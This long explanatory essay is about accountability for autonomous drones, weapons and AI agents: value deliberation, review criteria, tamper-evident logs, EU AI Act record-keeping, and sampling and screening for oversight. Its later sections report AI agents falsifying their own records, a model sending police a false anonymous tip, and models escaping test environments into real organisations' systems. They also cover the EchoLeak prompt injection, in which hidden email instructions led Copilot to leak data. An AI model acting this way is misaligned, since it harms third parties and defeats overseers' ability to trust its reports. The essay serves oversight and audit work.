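In the interpretation stage, the people involved turn values into norms, and norms into requirements that concern only the system's inputs and outputs. They write each link as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a program that decides on mortgages, for example, the bank and its customers might agree after discussion that asking only for information the tax agency already holds counts as respecting privacy in mortgage applications. The requirement is then that no other personal data enters the program. They also record what each requirement is for, using a second kind of link that runs from the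 requirements back up to the values.

Fairness is harder to define because it has several meanings. Aler Tubella and colleagues distinguish fairness between the bank and the customer, fairness between customers, and fairness over time. For fairness between the bank and the customer, they suggest that the bank should lend if the loan is below 70% of what it could recover by selling the property, or if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. For fairness between customers, they suggest that customers in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes within $100 a month of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. They don't defend these numbers, and they point out that bias can enter through the definition of a similar customer. For example, if the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours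 people with permanent jobs.

In the observation stage, a reviewer compares only the system's inputs and outputs with the requirements. One application and its outcome are enough to check the 30% rule, but checking that similar customers received similar decisions requires data on many applications. Neither check requires access to the bank's software, which may be a trade secret or a neural network that nobody can readily interpret.

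Some norms are easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. A bank can train a neural network on its past decisions so that it tends to treat like cases alike. It is much harder to verify that no decision departs from similar ones by more than a set percentage. The method therefore calls for requirements that a machine can verify with the time and resources available, and for checks that run quickly and use few resources.

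A criterion can also be too strict or too loose. A rule that mortgage interest may never exceed 1.5 times the central bank's rate allows 6% when that rate is 4%, but when the rate falls to zero, lenders cannot charge any interest. Setting the limit at two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids that problem, but Aler Tubella and colleagues think it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

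They also write that a system which stays inside the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value. This guarantee holds only for the interpretation of the value that people chose, so someone who rejects that interpretation has no reason to accept the guarantee. Inputs and outputs also reveal little about reasons, so a failed check, like the drone's position trace over the helipad, gives a reviewer reason to question the actor but not yet to reach a verdict.

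It therefore matters who sets the criteria. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises this issue about a different framework, also called Glassbox, which puts experts' knowledge into an explicit network of probabilities. Someone with the authority to do so has to specify the network, and there has to be a way to settle disagreements between experts. The paper warns that institutions may give more weight to orderly, auditable traces than to a language model's bare answer, which makes mistakes in the underlying structure more serious. A page of passed checks after a drone flight could mislead a parliament in the same way. But people can at least inspect and challenge an explicit structure.

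### A study of value deliberation

Verdiesen adapted the Glass Box method to drones and autonomous weapons, and applied its norms to the human operators as well as the machine. To find out which values the norms should serve, Verdiesen ran a value deliberation, a structured process in which people discuss the values at stake before choosing between solutions. The procedure was based on a method by Pigmans, which aims for mutual understanding rather than consensus.

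Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, and 14 took part in two online sessions, one with six people and one with eight. They included military personnel, researchers, policymakers and people from industry. Two completed a questionnaire at the wrong point in the procedure, which left 12 usable sets of answers.

In the scenario, an autonomous aircraft armed with missiles protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from them. The participants considered six options:

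- A: The aircraft recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more.
- B: It recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack.
- C: It recognises the weapons and attacks without asking.
- D: It also uses facial recognition to identify all three people behind the rock as members of an opposing group, with 99% confidence, and attacks without asking.
- E: It makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack.
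- F: None of these is acceptable.

Before the session, each participant wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of every option and ranked the options by acceptability. During the session, they picked the values relevant to each option from a list of 16 and marked whether the option promoted or threatened each one. They then discussed the values and ranked the options again.

The first ranking, from most to least acceptable, was A, B, E, C, D, F. The second was A, B, E, D, C, F. The only change was that D overtook C. Of the two attacks without permission, the group now preferred the one that followed a positive identification. Most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to, and Verdiesen suggests that the discussion influenced some of them unconsciously. That is possible, but there were only 12 people and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without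 a discussion, so participants might equally have wavered for no particular reason. It seems more significant that the three options in which the aircraft could not attack on its own came first both times.

In the discussion, an expert in computer vision considered 99% confidence too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise thought the figure made the system more reliable. Even a threshold that looks precise can mean different things to the people who have to apply it. Participants also named values missing from the list, including distinction (telling combatants from civilians), necessity and precaution, which are established principles in the law of war. Reviewers may never test for values left off the list.

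### A simulated drone mission

For the practical part of the thesis, Verdiesen simulated the planning and evaluation of a flight by an autonomous surveillance drone. The drone was unarmed because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon. Its task was to gather intelligence over an area before soldiers went in.

The simulation used three norms from existing Dutch military practice. The drone had to stay inside its area of operation, keep out of a restricted operating zone, and avoid an electronic warfare threat, a place where an enemy could interfere with its electronics. Each norm was turned into a criterion by defining it with GPS coordinates. Verdiesen modelled the procedure as a Coloured Petri Net, a diagram in which tokens move from one state to another as events occur.

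The pre-flight model starts with checks for a map and suitable weather. If there is no map, the planners request one, and if the weather is bad, they replan the mission. The next step is to check the three criteria. If the boundaries of the area of operation are unknown, for example, the process loops back until someone supplies them. Once the criteria are met, the process moves on to calculating a flight path and seeking approval. If the approver refuses, the planners must resolve the reason before continuing. After approval, they request a drone, which flies the mission and returns to the pool.

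After the flight, a person checks the drone's track against the three criteria and, in parallel, against the planned path. Both results go into a debrief report, whether or not the drone complied. If the drone crossed the restricted zone, the report records that norm as violated. It also records any departure from the planned path.

The two checks can give different answers, which helps the reviewer find the cause of a problem. A drone may leave its path to avoid a storm and still respect all three norms. If it follows its path but crosses a restricted zone because the planners used outdated boundaries, the reviewer should look at the planning before the drone.

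The simulation flagged modelled violations. It shows that people can set criteria before a flight and evaluate them afterwards while treating the drone as a black box, but it does not show how often reviewers would miss a violation on real missions. Verdiesen calls it a toy example and notes that it covers a single tactical case and that no one has validated it rigorously. It also assumes that the drone has no contact with its operators during the flight, so nobody can notice a violation at the time or intervene.

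Two further limits seem at least as important. First, all three norms concern location, which is about the easiest thing to check. Verdiesen names privacy near a village as a possible extension, along with other "fuzzier norms". Second, the simulation started from rules the military already had and didn't use the values from the deliberation. Verdiesen is convinced that people can translate such values into observable norms, but leaves open how far they can do so.

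The model also treats the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum. But the organisation that planned the flight is the one that must give an account, and an internal debrief can only be a first step towards giving that account to someone outside the organisation.

### How a review changes the next mission

Verdiesen adds a review stage to the Glass Box method. After deployment, a forum examines the results and passes its findings back to the people who interpret the values, so that findings from one mission change the criteria for the next.

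An invented sequel to option D shows how it would work. The aircraft has attacked the three people behind the rock. During the after-action review, investigators find that the facial recognition software identified two of them with 100% confidence and the third with only 97%. The average is 99%, so the system treated the criterion as met. An outside audit committee traces the problem to the technical requirement, which used the group's average instead of a figure for each person.

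This problem gets worse as the group grows. With ten people, the average would still be 99% if the software were certain of nine and only 90% confident about the tenth. The obvious correction is to require 99% confidence for each person.

To organise that correction, Verdiesen borrows a framework from Gigler and colleagues, based partly on practice at the World Bank. It asks organisations to specify the purpose of the feedback, who takes part, the process, the tools and the surrounding environment. In the example, a supervisory body and the audit committee supply the findings. Engineers then change the requirement, and a weapon review committee assesses the system before the military uses it again. Such committees carry out the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Verdiesen thinks autonomous weapons need these reviews more often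 than ordinary weapons do, and recommends an international standard because few countries have a formal procedure and those procedures differ.

Feedback can alter a requirement, the norm above it or the choice of values. Adjusting the requirement is not always enough, though reviewers may be tempted to do only that because it is the easiest change. One participant in the deliberation objected to the image recognition itself on privacy grounds, and a stricter confidence threshold would not address that objection.

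The loop can also weaken criteria. If a system keeps failing a requirement, the method allows people to change either the system or the requirement. Requirements are sometimes relaxed because they are unreasonable and sometimes because the operator wants an easier test, so a body other than the operator should approve any relaxation and publish its reasons.

### Where criteria go wrong

A criterion can be easy to measure but fail to capture the value behind it. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) examines a draft European rule that required an automated car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cut in ahead of it, if there was enough time to react and brake. The rule measured that time from when the other vehicle was more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The analysis calls the 30 centimetres arbitrary and argues that the draft leaves out common dangerous situations. A car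 could recognise many cut-ins earlier, and when a vehicle cuts in at very close range, the car may have to steer because braking will not be enough. A car could comply with such a rule even if it crashed after ignoring an obvious cut-in until it was too late to stop.

The usual sign that criteria fail to capture a value is an accident or near miss in which the system met all of them. Reviewers who look only at violations will miss these cases, so they should also examine some incidents without violations. Another warning sign is conflicting results from different measures of the same value. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses the requirements of UN Regulation No. 157 as pass-or-fail checks alongside other measures, such as collisions per unit of distance and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that brakes late and violently might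 keep the required distance but have very high jerk. The conflict doesn't show which measure is right, but it gives reviewers a reason to reconsider what they wanted the value to protect.

Norms can also conflict. Aler Tubella and colleagues imagine a couple who apply for a mortgage while expecting a child and plan to work part-time after the birth, which would cut their income by a quarter. Payments that take 28% of their income now would then take about 37%, well over the 30% threshold. It seems fair to the bank that they disclose the plan, but they may be entitled to keep it private. The rule about tax information is a compromise between fairness and privacy, and it works because the bank adopts it before anyone applies.

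Criteria conflict when no available action would have satisfied all of them. The surveillance drone would face such a conflict if its only way around a restricted zone led through the electronic warfare threat. Planners can set priorities for the conflicts they foresee. For other conflicts, the operator should have to explain which norm was set aside and why, and the forum can decide whether that was reasonable and whether the planners should have foreseen the conflict.

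Other norms need judgement that no threshold can replace. In the law of war, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The two sides of that comparison have no common unit. A limit of two civilian deaths per strike would be easy to check, but it would permit two deaths for a trivial gain. A norm may be of this kind if well-informed reviewers with the same evidence still reach different verdicts.

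Parts of the decision can still become criteria. Verdiesen suggests designing weapons to show the variables behind a decision, such as the expected collateral damage of different ways of attacking, along with sensor images of the site. A reviewer could then check whether the commander had an estimate of civilian harm, looked at alternatives and had the authority to approve the strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose work Verdiesen discusses, propose "if-then" rules for human supervision. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a human must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. A reviewer can largely check whether such a rule was followed.

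A forum that deliberates and gives its reasons should continue to weigh lives against military advantage. A made-up numerical threshold would be more predictable, and the operator may reasonably complain about the difference, but it would not establish whether the military advantage justified the loss of life. Publishing the forum's reasons reduces the problem over time, because later commanders can see how it treated similar cases.

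Finally, people sometimes write the norm after the event. Once they know how a strike ended, they can easily devise a rule that the strike breaks, and hindsight makes the rule look obvious. The clearest evidence of this is a rule dated after the strike, but a rule that fits one incident in every detail and hardly any other is also suspect. Organisations can guard against this by keeping dated versions of their criteria, judging past conduct by the version in force at the time, and applying the revised version from the next mission onwards.

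In the facial recognition example, the forum would first have to establish what the 99% criterion meant when the aircraft took off. If the written rule clearly applied to each person, the system violated it. If the rule was unclear on this point, the forum shouldn't pretend otherwise, but it can still ask who approved such a vague rule for a lethal weapon. Where no specific criterion covered the conduct, the forum can apply a broader norm that already existed, such as the duty to take precautions to spare civilians, as long as it acknowledges that it is exercising judgement.

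## Keeping records that a reviewer can rely on

Whoever decides what a system records also decides, before any incident, which failings a reviewer can find. In the facial recognition example, investigators found the mistake only because the aircraft had stored a separate confidence figure for each of the three people. If it had stored only the average, they would have concluded that the system met its 99% criterion and had no reason to look further.

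### What a stranger should be able to work out

Unlike the people who built or ran a system, a regulator or a court can't fill gaps in its records from memory. A fair test of a record is therefore whether an outsider could use it to answer six questions about an incident. The table applies these questions to the drone that crossed the hospital helipad.

| Question | Evidence | What stays unsettled without it |
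|---|---|---|
| What did the system sense? | Position, battery level, camera images | Whether the drone swerved to avoid a crane |
| What was it told? | The delivery order, the map of closed zones and the map's date | Whether the planner ignored the closure or never received it |
| Which version ran? | Version numbers and settings of the route planner | Whether other drones have the same fault |
| What did it do? | The planned route, the commands to the motors, the path flown | Whether the drone followed its own plan |
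| Who could have intervened? | The controller on duty, the alerts on her screen, her power to recall the drone | Whether a person missed a chance to stop it |
| What followed? | Diverted helicopters, complaints, changes to the map | How serious the incident was and whether the company dealt with it |

Operators can easily neglect the fifth question. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, describes companies that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight. A chart shows who manages whom, but to judge whether anyone could have stopped the drone, a reviewer needs to know who was on duty, what she was authorised to do, what should have prompted her to act and whom she could call for help.

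### Records of the whole process

Most of the evidence about what the drone did comes from the drone itself, but the explanation may lie in decisions people made months earlier. Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that accountability requires traceability, which means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. With traceable records, the aviation authority could follow the helipad route back to the planner's learned preference for saving battery, then to the objective engineers trained it on, and to the manager who chose that objective.

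*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. NIST, the American standards body, also wants people to be able to trace security-relevant actions to whoever they were taken for, which is useful when one company's agent acts for another company's customer. But *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that a traced record contains no judgement of the conduct. For example, a reference number may link a software change to the manager who requested it without showing whether she should have requested it.

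Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, also look at the whole process. They borrow from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public officials. These courts mostly examine how an official decided, not whether the answer was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. A reviewer can examine much of a mortgage program this way without understanding its neural network. She can check which facts about applicants the designers used, which past cases they trained the program on, and what the bank entered about a particular applicant.

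Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if the people responsible keep suitable records at all four of its stages:

- Commissioning: why the organisation wanted the system, which risks it assessed, and what it bought on what terms.
- Model building: where the data came from, how developers prepared it, and how they trained and tested the model.
- Decision-making: how staff used the system, what went in and came out each time, and what happened as a result.
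- Investigation: what earlier audits found, what the organisation changed in response, and what it disclosed to whom.

The records an agency keeps when it commissions a system can determine whether a later review is possible. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that protected it as intellectual property. An agency can avoid this by writing a right of audit into the contract before signing it.

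Reviewers need records of how a model was built because these show what the developers meant by words like "fair". Critics said that an American program for predicting reoffending was racially biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. The program could not in practice have satisfied both definitions of fairness, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose, and why.

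Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of the decision-making stage show what actually happened, since daily practice tends to depart from the written procedure. For example, a benefits office might require staff to study every file that a program flags. If the log shows that they confirmed each flag within four seconds, the procedure is poor evidence that they used their own judgement.

This approach works better for decisions about people than for collisions. A court looks largely at the quality of the process, and it can send a flawed decision back to be made again. After a crash, the reviewer also needs to know distances and speeds, which even flawless commissioning papers don't provide.

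### Recorders for cars, robots and AI agents

UN Regulation No. 157, the source of the lane-change thresholds in the previous section, also requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a data storage system. It records the date and time of certain events, such as the system switching on or off, a demand that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision. The log is mainly used to settle whether the car or the person was driving. That is often the first thing in dispute, because a driver who faces prosecution may blame the system and the manufacturer may blame the driver. But to work out how hard an approaching car had to brake, a reviewer needs the gap between the cars and both their speeds, which a list of events doesn't show.

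In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant data about its internal state, so that investigators could discover how and why the robot caused an accident. If a care robot knocked over a patient, for example, a log of events might show only that the robot started moving at 10:14, while the ethical black box could show whether its sensors had picked up the patient and what task it was carrying out.

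Much of what goes wrong with software agents happens in other people's software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out three kinds of information that investigators need.

Activity logs record all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. (The section on reconstruction covers how far that reasoning can serve as evidence.) Ezell and colleagues want separate logs for each component, because the fault may lie in the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes messages between the model and its tools. A coding agent might fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding didn't pass every error message to the model. If the log showed only the agent's actions, the failure would look like poor judgement by the model.

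System documentation covers the exact version, how the developer trained it and what changed since the previous version. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. The company thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Even with full access, it found the cause hard to identify, and an outsider without a change log would have had little chance of finding it.

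Tool information covers the programs and accounts the agent used. If an agent buys the wrong item, an investigator may need to know what was in the shopping cart before, during and after the purchase. Some tool information never appears in the agent's own log. For instance, browser screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

Public accounts of a flaw can leave out what a reviewer needs to explain it. In the case of EchoLeak, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, and public advisories describe what happened. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot tell whether the assistant mistook the hidden instructions for the user's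 own or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. To find out, and to judge the fix properly, investigators would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, and the change log for Microsoft's defences.

| Design | Main contents | Question it answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage under UN Regulation No. 157 | Timed events | Was the car or the person driving? | Little evidence about the traffic around the car |
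| Ethical black box | Continuous sensor data and internal state | What did the robot detect, and how did it respond? | Large files, with recordings of bystanders |
| Ezell and colleagues' list for agents | Inputs, outputs, reasoning, versions and tools | Which part of the system, or of its surroundings, failed? | Private data, spread across several companies |

The three designs would work better together than alone. A delivery drone could keep a small log of events for every flight and save detailed sensor data only from the minutes around an alert. Because the alert may fail to go off, the drone should also save complete data from a random sample of flights with no alert.

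### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under *Article 12* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, systems classed as high-risk must be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

AAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This minimum protects the privacy of passers-by who did not match anyone. A reviewer can use these logs to study false matches but may be unable to count the people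 the system missed.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a bank that rents a system running on the supplier's computers may have few logs to keep.

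As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.
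- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because legislators chose fixed dates rather than dates that depend on when the standards arrive.

Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because a system already on the market when its date arrives comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The company may keep selling new units of the unchanged model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the supervisor within the Commission, order operators in its remit to keep the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. This power is useful once the office suspects a problem,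 but it cannot recover logs that an operator has already deleted.

### A log that exposes later changes

A company that expects a penalty has a motive to edit its log. Engineers cannot stop someone who controls the computer from editing the log, but they can make edits detectable. They usually do this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function, finding different data with the same hash is infeasible.

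In a hash-chained log, each entry stores a hash of the previous hash joined to the new record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

This is easy to check by hand with a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record, and keeps the last three digits. The records are the drone's distance from the helipad in metres, taken once a minute, and the chain starts from an agreed value of 500.

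| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 31 × 500 + 120 = 15,620 | 620 |
| 2 | 15 | 31 × 620 + 15 = 19,235 | 235 |
| 3 | 90 | 31 × 235 + 90 = 7,375 | 375 |

When the flight ends, the company sends the last hash, 375, to the aviation authority. A week later, an employee changes the second record from 15 metres to 215. If he changes nothing else, anyone who repeats the calculation for that entry gets 435, while the log still contains 235. If he is more careful, he also recalculates the later hashes:

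second hash: 31 × 620 + 215 = 19,435, which gives 435

third hash: 31 × 435 + 90 = 13,575, which gives 575

The log is now internally consistent, so an inspector who had only the company's file would find nothing wrong. But the authority holds 375 and the file ends in 575, so somebody has changed it. The comparison doesn't show which entry was altered. To narrow that down, the company would have to send hashes more often. That would also leave fewer entries exposed, since an employee can still rewrite, unnoticed, anything logged since the last hash was sent.

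The toy function is too weak for real use because the employee could also change the third record to 890, and the chain would end in 375 again. Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, make it infeasible to find a second change that hides the first.

For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. One respondent reported this kind of tampering: colleagues had made mass changes to data to fit their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. If the organisation had deposited a hash of the data every evening, the auditors could have noticed that the file they were given did not match the deposited hashes.

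### Why an unaltered record can still be false

The chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the deposit. If a faulty receiver placed the drone 215 metres from the helipad when it was 15 metres away, the log would contain the wrong distance from the start. Every hash would match the false entry, and so would the authority's copy. The chain also wouldn't show an event that nobody logged.

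Ordinary mistakes in records are common enough to worry about. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 16% of respondents said their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies it could not reconcile. Another 23% said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. These percentages are rough, because respondents were recruited online and most had no more than five years of experience. The survey probably missed some problems too, since respondents could report only those that someone had noticed.

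Accurate entries can also mislead. Some employers log when staff tap a card at the office door, and some staff have responded by tapping in and leaving soon after. Each entry is true, but the log is poor evidence that someone spent the day at the office. Amazon reacted by counting only visits of at least two hours.

AI agents have falsified parts of their own records. A separate program should therefore capture the agent's inputs and actions as they pass through the scaffolding and store them on a computer where the agent has no permission to add, edit or delete anything. The agent can still write a summary of its work, but reviewers should keep that summary separate from the log. A hash chain does not replace this separation, because an agent that writes the entries can put a false one into a valid chain.

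Records that the operator does not control provide a further check. The aviation authority can compare the drone's log with radar or the hospital's cameras, and a reviewer can check an agent's log of its purchases against a bank's list of payments. These comparisons work only if the clocks agree. If the drone's clock and the camera's differ by two minutes, the log could place the drone safely past the helipad at the moment the camera filmed it overhead.

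### How much to keep, for how long, and where

Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, even though nobody knows which detail a future review will need. Storage costs money, and a reviewer who receives millions of undifferentiated entries may never find the important one. A company could also overload her with data on purpose. They recommend keeping information that is relevant to the particular actor and forum, accurate, proportionate to the scrutiny required, and comprehensible to the people who will use it. For example, an engineer at the drone company may want raw motor data, while a hospital manager needs a map with times on it.

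Detailed records can also do harm. Drones that film their routes also film gardens and bedroom windows, and the police may want the footage. An office agent's transcript may contain medical letters or salary details. Only 18% of the people Chappidi and colleagues surveyed agreed that the reuse of records for other purposes was a concern, which looks complacent. It helps to restrict access and to log who looked at which records and when.

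Operators can reduce both problems by keeping some kinds of data longer than others. Suppose a company's 1,000 drones each fly five hours a day, and each hour of flight produces 2 gigabytes of video and 2 megabytes of position and event data. The fleet then produces 10 terabytes of video a day, but only 10 gigabytes of position and event data. A month of video takes up 300 terabytes, while five years of the other data takes up about 18. By deleting the video after a month, the company could remove most of the intrusive material and still let a reviewer look for patterns over several years.

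Ezell and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for agents. Developers would keep complete logs for an initial period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set a longer period from the start for risky settings, such as agents that make financial decisions. In 2025, Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. Some approved customers can arrange for the developer to store nothing by default, which protects confidential work but may leave an investigator with no transcript.

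How long logs should be kept depends mainly on how long harm takes to come to light. A crash is obvious the same day, but bias in a scoring program may go unnoticed for years. The AI Act's six-month minimum looks short for a system like that. The AI Office can act on an infringement for five years, so in a case within its remit, a deployer that kept logs for only the minimum could have deleted the evidence four and a half years before the deadline. The Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which should mean well over six months for a scoring program.

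Privacy law may require a company to erase personal data, but removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain would look like tampering. Engineers can avoid this conflict by storing personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. The chain then still verifies after the company deletes the data, though nobody can read the deleted content. Engineers should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise, someone could hash likely names until one matched the hash left in the chain.

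For most commercial systems, the best default seems to be for the operator to keep the full log and a regulator to hold only the hashes. The regulator can then detect changes while learning almost nothing private. But a hash cannot restore a log that the operator has lost or destroyed, so the rules should treat a missing log as a breach in itself. Otherwise, careless operators would do better to lose their records than to produce them.

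An autonomous weapon's records may be the only evidence of a death, so a full encrypted copy should go to a body outside the chain of command soon after each mission. The military will object that the copy could expose its sensors and tactics to an enemy. One answer is to split the decryption key so that neither the military nor the outside body can open the file alone. The military could then block a review by withholding its half, but a court could hold a spare copy of that half.

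## Choosing which behaviour to review

Operators of autonomous systems keep far more records than anyone can read. The case study *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 transcripts of AI agents attempting hacking exercises, a small set by current standards, though many were more than 10,000 words long. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that automated monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, review 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on one internal platform, of which people read about 50.

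How a forum chooses its cases matters at least as much as how well it reviews them. Cases can reach a reviewer in four ways, and each way misses different kinds of cases.

| How the case arrives | Example | What this route misses |
|---|---|---|
| An incident or near miss | A drone clips a lamp post | Bad conduct that happened to do no harm, and harm that nobody noticed |
| A complaint | A customer reports a purchase she never authorised | Harm that victims cannot see or do not connect with the system |
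| A random sample | An inspector reads 500 runs picked by lottery | Rare failings |
| An automated screen of all records | A program flags every run in which an agent used somebody else's password | Failings that the screen does not look for, cannot recognise or never receives |

### Incidents and complaints

Incidents are easy to find and often important, so a forum should review nearly all the serious ones. But they are a poor basis for general conclusions. Suppose the battery was low in nine out of ten drone flights that crashed last year, and also in nine out of ten that ended safely. A reviewer who studied only the crashes might blame the battery, because they couldn't see that low batteries were just as common on safe flights. Near misses add some useful cases, but someone has to recognise and report them, and employees who expect to be blamed have a reason to keep quiet.

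Complaints miss harm that victims do not notice, as with the Dutch benefit applicants, or cannot trace to its source. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through an online form and left the optional name and contact fields blank. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip was marked as spam. A police officer could not have told from the tip that a program had written it, or whose program it was.

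### Random samples

A random sample does not depend on anyone noticing anything, but it has to be very large to catch a rare failing.

Suppose an agent commits a certain violation once in every 10,000 runs, so that p = 0.0001. The chance that a randomly chosen run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n such runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation needs enough runs to bring that figure down to 5%:

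(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 runs. If each transcript has 10,000 words and she reads 250 words a minute, reading them all will take her about ten working years. The formula also assumes that she recognises every violation she reads. If she overlooks one in five, she needs about 37,400 runs.

The same formula helps to interpret a sample with no violations. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Rearranging this gives the rule of three. If n random runs contain no violation, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. For a system that makes a million runs a year, the rate after 300 clean runs could still be 1%, or 10,000 violations a year, while 30,000 clean runs would lower the limit to one in 10,000, or 100 violations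 a year.

A finding of no cases therefore means little without the number of runs reviewed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That result is more reassuring the more runs the scan covered and the more reliably it would have recognised a hack.

Reviewers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the runs where they expect violations. If all the violations occur in the 1% of runs in which the agent can reach the internet, the rate among those runs is one in 100, and reviewing about 300 of them is enough. But the reviewer has to guess correctly where the violations are, so she should still draw part of the sample from the other runs. The forum should draw the sample itself, from a list of runs the operator has already deposited. Otherwise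 the operator can leave out runs that would reflect badly on it.

### Screening every record

An automated screen looks at every run, so it has a chance of catching even a one-off violation. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a million runs contain ten violations, and the screen catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) but also flags 1% of the clean runs:

real violations flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9

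clean runs flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

The reviewer receives about 10,000 flagged runs, of which only nine are real violations. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes more than 800 hours, and after several hundred false alarms in a row she may well start dismissing flags out of habit. The tenth violation is among the roughly 990,000 runs that nobody will look at.

Making the first screen stricter is seldom enough. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about nine in a million, and a screen that strict would probably miss many more violations. The usual solution is to add a second, slower and more careful check of only the cases that the first screen flagged. The table assumes that this second check has the same error rates as the first.

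| | Real violations | Clean runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the first stage | 9 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second stage | 8.1 | 100 | About 1 in 13 |

A person can read 108 runs in nine hours, but the two stages together catch only 81% of the violations, because each stage discards some real cases along with the false ones. The calculation also assumes that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's. If both stages wrongly flag the same harmless but odd-looking runs, most of the 10,000 false alarms will remain.

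### Anthropic's searches in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a configuration mistake connected Claude to the internet and Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

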